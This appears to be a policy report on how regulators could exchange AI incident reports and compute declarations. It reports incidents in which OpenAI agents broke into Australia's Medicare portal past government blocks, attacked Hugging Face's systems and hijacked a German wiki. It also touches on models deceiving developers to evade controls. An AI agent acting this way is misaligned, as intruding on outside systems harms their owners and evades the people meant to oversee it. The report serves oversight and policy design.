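KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. In future, the company would notify the affected organisation before it fully understood a breach. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during tests, which let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

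The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

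Faster reports will contain more mistakes. In September Marles said the agent's visits to three other Australian websites appeared to be entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the site of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A foreign regulator that received only the September account would have needed a correction.

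### Would an agreement between regulators have helped?

In the Medicare case, a bilateral arrangement probably would not have helped Australia learn of the breach sooner. There is no sign that the company had reported it to any authority before 10 September, so no regulator appears to have had a report to share with Australia.

An agreement could have been more useful afterwards. Information Age reported that more than 100 organisations received notifications. If those organisations were in several countries, each government would have seen only some of the cases, and an agreement could have let regulators compare them to find out whether the same kind of failure kept recurring.

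OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

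Foreign regulators could read about this attack in the news, so a confidential exchange would not have given them the first warning, though it might have given them details that the public did not have. The publicity also led OpenAI to search its records and find the Medicare breach, which a confidential warning might not have done.

A third case gives more support to an exchange. OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The OpenAI report that the European Commission acknowledged in September was about this wiki, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune (2026).

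If the report reached the Commission's AI Office well before September, the office knew before Australia did that OpenAI's agents were interfering with outside websites. Under a confidentiality arrangement, it could have warned Australian officials, who could then have asked OpenAI whether its agents had entered any government sites. But if the report arrived after the Reuters story, a warning would have added little to what they could already read.

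### What companies have to report

OpenAI explained its silence by saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment (unintended behaviour by AI). OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

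Fortune wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki. This is probably true of the wiki incident, but US states have begun to require some reports. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

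The Act sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and the agent evaded the Australian government's blocks, not its developer's, so California's duty probably did not apply.

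California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state may pass them to its legislature and governor, to other state agencies and to the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Foreign regulators are not on the list of recipients, so a country that wanted the reports would need California to create a new legal route, or would have to ask a federal agency that had received them.

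New York's equivalent law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York could therefore receive a report of the same event 12 days before California does. The EU's voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Australia plans a broader reporting duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. It announced that companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue", as CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* put it. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties on companies that don't quickly notify the government of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not yet set the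 reporting period and does not plan to introduce the law until 2027.

HeadTopics reported that companies reporting incidents in time should get some protection from penalties. As with leniency in cartel cases, that protection would be worth less if another country could use the report to fine the company. A purpose limitation could let the recipient use the report to fix a danger but not to punish the company that disclosed it.

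### The OECD's common format

Regulators with different reporting laws could still use the same form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed one for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, with 29 criteria that serve as its fields. They began with 88 possible criteria from three OECD sources and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that supplied important details the ten left out.

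Seven fields are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity
- the type of harm

The OECD's form makes the date and country of the incident, the name of the AI system and the company that developed it optional. This makes sense because members of the public may fill in the form and may not know these details. A regulator would need them to act, and the OECD allows anyone who adapts the form to make more fields mandatory.

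Many fields have a fixed list of answers, which makes reports easier to sort and compare. For example, severity is rated as "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" or "disaster".

Two authorities could still classify the same event differently. Under the OECD's definitions, an incident leads to actual harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. One country might record the Medicare breach as a hazard because nobody lost personal data, while another might count the intrusion itself as harm to property. The device regulators avoid some of these differences by maintaining detailed codes that they revise every year.

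The form also has no field for marking a report as preliminary or final, or for limiting who may read it. It was meant partly for the AI Incidents Monitor, a public OECD website, so it didn't need secrecy rules. According to Perset and colleagues, the format will help jurisdictions share knowledge "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws". In a framework agreement, the form could serve the same purpose as the common file layout for tax data, but the authorities would have to write the confidentiality terms themselves.

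### What classification would remove

Australia has published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. An incident report could be divided in a similar way. Four kinds of content are the most likely to attract classification:

| Content | OECD fields where it might appear | Reason to classify it | What could still travel |
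|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness that nobody has fixed | Steps to reproduce the incident, supporting material | An attacker could use it | Advice to update or disconnect the affected product |
| A government victim | Country, affected stakeholders, critical infrastructure | It could show an adversary which public systems are vulnerable | The sector and the kind of harm |
| A dangerous capability | Tasks of the system, level of autonomy, link to the model | It could show a hostile group which model to misuse | The severity and a general warning about the type of system |
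| An intelligence source | Description, additional information | It could expose an informant or a method of surveillance | Facts that the developer or the victim supplied independently |

Details of a security weakness may need to stay secret only until it is fixed, so an authority could send a short warning at once and the technical details after the repair. An intelligence source may need protection for decades, so the sender should keep material about it out of the main report from the start.

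The OECD form makes this harder because, although the steps to reproduce an incident are optional, supporting material is mandatory, and the most informative material might be the records of the attack. A version for regulators could let the sender state that it is withholding such records. The recipient would then know what to ask for if its own staff had the necessary clearance.

Another option is to replace details with broad categories, such as "Asia-Pacific" for Australia. This hides less than it may appear to, because few companies build the most advanced models and there may be few serious incidents to report.

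Suppose a group of authorities shares 40 reports a year, and each report gives the developer (one of five), the region (one of four), the quarter, and the severity (one of two levels). That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 160 possible combinations. If every combination were equally likely, the chance that no other report matched a given one would be (159/160)<sup>39</sup>, or about 78%. Someone who already knew those four facts about an incident could usually identify its report and read the rest of it.

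Removing the region and the quarter would leave ten combinations, and the chance that a report had no match would fall to (9/10)<sup>39</sup>, or less than 2%. Privacy researchers call a set of records *k*-anonymous when each record shares its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. This protection can still fail if the matching records also share a sensitive detail. If four matching reports all describe an attack on a hospital, a reader who knows that a particular incident is among them learns that its victim was a hospital.

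Public information makes it easier to match records in a shared register to specific incidents. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Medicare case that gives the date, the company and the portal. An outsider who obtained the register could use that entry to find the matching record, even if the record described the case only broadly. But there is also little point in withholding these facts from a foreign regulator, since anyone can look them up.

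Broad categories also make a report less useful to the people who need to act on it. A regulator told only that a serious incident happened somewhere in its region cannot tell which organisation to warn. Broad categories are better suited to annual statistics shared with a large group, with full reports going to partners that have confidentiality arrangements. Device regulators use two channels in much the same way.

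### From the Call for Control to the Paris Declaration

Governments made several proposals for sharing incident reports in the autumn of 2026. The first was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an initiative of Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Representatives of 21 countries signed it at first, and nine more countries soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and South Africa and the president of the European Commission, but the United States and China did not sign.

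The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before they deploy models. It asks governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". That phrase does not specify whether governments should send each other individual reports or just publish what they learn.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more specific suggestion on 28 October, after a virtual meeting that Støre and Stubb hosted. He said interested countries could start with a pilot to develop and test ways of sharing incident information securely, and move to a wider framework later. He wanted the exchange to cover near misses as well as serious failures, and compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes.

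A voluntary pilot fits the opt-in approach, because a cautious government could wait for the results before joining. But Wong did not say whether each participant could choose its partners or would share with the whole group. Reports of near misses would also be hard to obtain, because California's definition excludes most near misses and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, wants reporting them to stay mainly voluntary.

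On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered leaders, researchers and AI companies for an online meeting. The meeting produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

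The declaration's third commitment is to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but it does not require anyone to send a report. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that they sort incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cases and early signs of danger. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but they have not agreed to create one.

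In the same part of the declaration, policy makers make a firmer promise to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Such a channel could help when a company is slow to report. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so someone there could have told a government four weeks before the company did, although such a minor breach might not have counted as a systemic risk.

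Australia and Singapore were not among the original signatories in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that the United States, China, Google and Meta were also absent from the list. The declaration remains open to others. The newspaper Al Bayan reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

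After a summit between the US and Chinese presidents, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a separate channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios. The channel could carry urgent warnings between the two governments, which signed neither the Call nor the declaration. It would not give other countries access to what passes through it, and the announcement did not require companies to report incidents.

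### Can voluntary promises work?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, doubted that the Paris Declaration would achieve much. He told Global News that he had no objection to its contents, but that "if there is no teeth", with no regulators to follow up, "it will never work". The French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

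Wong answers such doubts by arguing that a pilot would show what works and build confidence before countries attempt a wider framework. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. A text that leaves each country's laws alone is easier to sign. Stubb also welcomed the presence of business leaders, whose companies hold the information that governments want.

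The Medicare case supports Martin-Bariteau's position on the duty to report. OpenAI was free to decide when to tell Australia and took at least four weeks, and its executives now accept that a legal requirement would set clearer expectations. The case is weaker evidence against a voluntary agreement between regulators. An exchange of AI incident reports could follow the tax model, with companies legally required to report and governments free to choose their partners.

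The governments have left most of this work for 2027. Australia intends to introduce its reporting law that year, and UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of his country's G20 presidency.

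## Compute declarations and the obstacles to exchanging them

Authorities could exchange compute declarations only if companies were required to make them, and in late 2026 few companies are. The laws that come closest to requiring them measure different things, so the resulting records would be hard to combine.

### Who has to declare computing power

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to declare compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold, or after the developer learns that it will, so notification may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The AI Office can also request technical documentation, which must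 state how much computation the training used and how long it took.

California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is ten times higher and includes computation used for later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. One analysis it cites projected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers of these models must publish information about them, but the law does not require developers to declare how many chips they use.

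South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties based on a training computation threshold. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, but they set no computation threshold.

The US government collects some of this information through export controls. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced US chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions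 of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppliers must ask the data centre how it checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Exporters must also file monthly reports on licence-free shipments to American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A supplier that relies on the exemption for computing power used only to recommend products or content must tell the US Commerce Department who the customer is and how much computing power it receives. This report is close to a compute declaration, except that a chip supplier makes it about someone else's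 customer.

The legal basis may be weak. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and supported a bill to extend its powers.

### The US reporting rule proposed in 2024

The United States had earlier come close to a direct reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to collect information on large AI models and computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months.

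The proposed rule covered training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also covered clusters with a theoretical speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. Companies would then have answered questions about matters such as the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule. If the rule had taken effect, the US government would have known about many of the largest training runs months in advance. Foreign authorities would have found that information very useful, and American developers would have had strong reasons to object to the government sharing it with them.

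### A training run split between two countries

Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued for international reporting at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He said a regime covering developers and compute providers "would enable detection of attempts to avoid domestic regulation", according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). His example was a developer that spreads one training run across several providers and countries so that no regulator notices its size.

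Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the peak rate of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. In practice, the developer gets 40% of that rate. The total is:

40,000 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Now suppose that half the chips are in one country and half in another. Each country hosts about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the run's FLOP. If both require data centres to report only training above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, neither receives a report. The authorities would have to collect declarations of smaller amounts and add them together to discover that the run had crossed the threshold.

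Splitting a training run between countries does not change the developer's duties, because the EU and California count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever the chips are. But an authority that suspects a developer of understating the total needs an independent record to check it against, and the data centres in its own country can supply only part of that record.

Chip counts alone would not be enough either, because the authorities would also need to know the chips' utilisation. If the slower connection between the two countries cut utilisation to 30%, the total would fall to 9.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, below the threshold. The authorities would also need a common reference for the run, in case the developer had rented each half through a different subsidiary. Without one, they might add together two unrelated runs, or count the same run twice if the developer had declared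 the full amount in both countries.

The US export threshold is low by comparison. By the same arithmetic, 750 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would need about 13 months to reach the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10<sup>26</sup>. A government that combined export records with training declarations would be comparing very different projects.

Malaysia has already faced a simpler version of the problem. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. American suppliers know who bought the chips, but Malaysian officials are better placed to check whether the chips are still in the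 country.

Malaysia plans to collect its own declarations. Data centres would have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and imports of GPUs, the type of chip most commonly used for AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government expects to introduce a data centre bill in 2027. Data centres would have to declare only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so a data centre with only Chinese chips would not have to declare any.

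### How far the comparison with banks goes

Cloud providers could report foreign customers as banks do in the tax system. A provider would identify a foreign customer and report the customer's computing use to its own country's authority, which would forward the record to the customer's home country. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks, but only to the US government.

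Providers often know less about their customers' activities than banks do. A bank's own records show the balance and the income. A cloud provider can count the hours a customer used its chips, but may not know whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. Some data centres only rent out space and power to customers that bring their own chips. These operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times.

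The tax timetable would also be too slow. Authorities have nine months after the end of the year to send bank data, which is acceptable because a tax debt can be collected later. On the same schedule, the record of a 90-day training run that began on 1 January 2027 could arrive as late as 30 September 2028, 18 months after the run ended.

Tax authorities exchange data on millions of accounts, and one saver's account reveals almost nothing about the country where the bank is. There may be only a few dozen AI models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a single record could reveal a company's next product. A full set of records would also show how much computing power a country has, which a rival government could use to decide which chips to restrict or which sites to attack. Some cloud customers will be armed forces, whose accounts are far more sensitive than personal savings accounts.

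The two governments may also want the record for different purposes. Tax authorities all use bank data to collect tax, but Malaysia would be helping to enforce an American restriction. In November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a local company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He could not see which law he would need to use if the company was buying chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

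The United States may have little reason to join a reciprocal exchange, because American suppliers can already demand information from foreign data centres as a condition of selling them chips. Its position on bank data is similar. Other governments have no comparable leverage over American cloud providers.

### What each part of a declaration would reveal

Some kinds of information in a declaration would be much easier to share than others. The table shows how US and European rules would probably treat the main fields.

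| Field | What is often public | What companies usually keep secret | How export controls apply | When a government might classify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Large sites, from permits and satellite images | Space rented under another company's name | Rarely restrict the address itself | An intelligence agency uses the site |
| Power | Planned capacity and grid connections | Hourly use, which could show when training starts | Rarely restrict the figure itself | It would help an attacker disable a sensitive site |
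| Chip count | Estimates for large owners | Exact numbers, types and delivery dates | Restrict the chips and some technical data about them | It shows the capacity set aside for military work |
| Customer | Large contracts that companies announce | Most other contracts | Require suppliers to ask who owns the customer | The customer is a defence or intelligence agency |
| Training run | Estimates made after a model's release | The size, dates and purpose of an unfinished run | May restrict technical details of the equipment | The model is for military or intelligence use |

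Outsiders already know a good deal about who owns the chips, but less about where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. It found the facilities housing only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Governments would therefore learn more from declarations about where chips are and how they are used than about who owns them.

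Power data is a poor substitute for a chip count. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's argument that determining the number of chips from electricity use alone is "virtually impossible". Johari gave the example of a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 50, so an estimate based on the reservation could be twice the true figure.

Some governments already collect power data, and others may soon. EU energy rules require reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, but exempt those that serve only defence or civil protection. In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026 would require annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. The reports would be public except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*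 (2026).

Customer names are harder to obtain and share. Tan said most Malaysian operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and he wanted the government to set up a secure reporting system first. Customer lists also go out of date. Under the US rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre later takes on a restricted customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An annual declaration could miss that change for months.

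A foreign authority would also have to consider who else might publish what it sends. On 19 November, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released US licensing records for chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the records showed government approval for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. A partner might reasonably worry that Congress would treat foreign records the same way. Such data is also easy to misinterpret. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, so anyone who used the licences to estimate Chinese capacity would have been badly wrong.

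Classification is likely to keep the records that matter most to a rival out of any exchange. A commercial data centre's chip count would not normally meet the US test of harm to national security, but it might if it revealed how much capacity an intelligence agency had reserved. Officials could also use the rules on compiling information to classify a national register of sites, even if each site's address were public.

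Trager accepted that countries might need national security exceptions to the reporting rules. Such exceptions would leave gaps in the totals. In the split run described above, if one country withheld its half because the customer was its defence ministry, the other would see only 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and conclude that the run was below the threshold. The first country could instead declare that it was withholding a record, but a rival might infer from that alone that a military project existed.

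### Ranges, delays and yes-or-no answers

Authorities could protect some of this information by sharing less detail. Trager suggested adopting privacy-preserving techniques and, where possible, reporting only metadata, such as the amount of computing used. How well this would work depends on what the recipient needs to know.

Countries could report a range instead of an exact figure. Suppose each country in the split run reports a share between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The total could then be anywhere from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the authorities could not tell whether the run crossed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If the range started at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead, two such reports would prove that the run had reached it. But if one country's share were 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the other's 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the smaller share would fall into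 a lower range, and the authorities would have to ask for more detail.

Each authority could reveal even less by confirming only whether a threshold was crossed. In the split run, however, both would truthfully answer no if asked whether their share exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so they would have to ask about a lower figure. If a run is divided among *n* countries, at least one must host 1/*n* of it or more. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP split between two countries, asking about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> would get at least one yes. With ten countries, the figure would have to be 10<sup>25</sup>, and many yes answers would then concern smaller models that nobody had split.

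A cryptographic method called secure multiparty computation could avoid this compromise by letting two authorities learn whether their combined figure exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without showing each other their own figures. They would still need to know that the figures belonged to the same run, and the method cannot detect a false figure.

Delaying a declaration by, say, a year would protect a company's plans and still let an authority check whether the developer had reported the right compute total, but the authority could not intervene during training. Tying the delay to the model's public release would be worse, because a developer may use a model internally for months or never release it. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was running in an internal test.

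Johari has offered a fourth approach, saying that if US authorities needed confirmation about particular chips, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". Malaysia would reveal very little, since it would only answer questions about chips the United States had already identified. But a country cannot ask about a data centre it does not know exists, and its questions may reveal whom it suspects.

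### Treaty proposals for declaring hardware

Some researchers want governments to go much further and declare their AI chips under a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included a registry of where chips are, and five included reports of how chips are used. Two of the proposals have the same lead author, so the eight are not entirely independent.

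One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a coalition led by the United States and China. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the upper limit.

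Governments would find existing chips through compulsory reports, sales records, intelligence, electricity use and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

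Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would mean giving up the US lead in AI and could create some openings for authoritarian control. They also accept that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement. Even a much smaller measure, the mechanism the United States and China planned for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

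Koopmanschap and Barten also identify a technical weakness. New chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of companies make them and the equipment they require. Chips already in use would mostly enter the system through their owners' declarations, so inspectors would need another way to find any that an owner left out. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. The 40,000 chips in the earlier example could be split among five sites of 8,000, each below that limit. Hidden sites will become harder to find as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

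An opt-in exchange could not solve this problem, because a government that wanted to hide a data centre could leave it out of its declarations or refuse to join. It is better suited to the narrower task Trager described, in which governments that want to enforce their rules help each other catch companies that evade them. The treaty proposals rely on inspections because they are intended for governments that do not trust each other.

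### What the November 2026 supply pact covers

In November 2026, the United States and several partners signed a pact on AI supply chains that might have seemed a natural place to exchange compute data. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that nine governments had agreed to it. The State Department's final list had ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

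The San Francisco Declaration, signed on 15 November, does not provide for any exchange of compute data. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and calls their protection a shared endeavour. It has no list of records to share, no confidentiality terms and no procedure for choosing partners. It also lists the unauthorised exposure of data from AI infrastructure as a danger, which could give a cautious signatory a reason to withhold a compute declaration.

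Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the signing, said the pact would let partners share information on where their supply chains need more suppliers. A government could share this information without revealing who uses its data centres. The signatories plan working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience. Either could later draft terms for exchanging chip records, but the declaration does not assign them this task.

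The United States remained suspicious of some countries that signed the pact. The day after the ceremony, the Commerce Department released its rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore. The rule also covers most shipments to the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Malaysia, which is not a signatory, asked the United States for its chip import records two weeks later.
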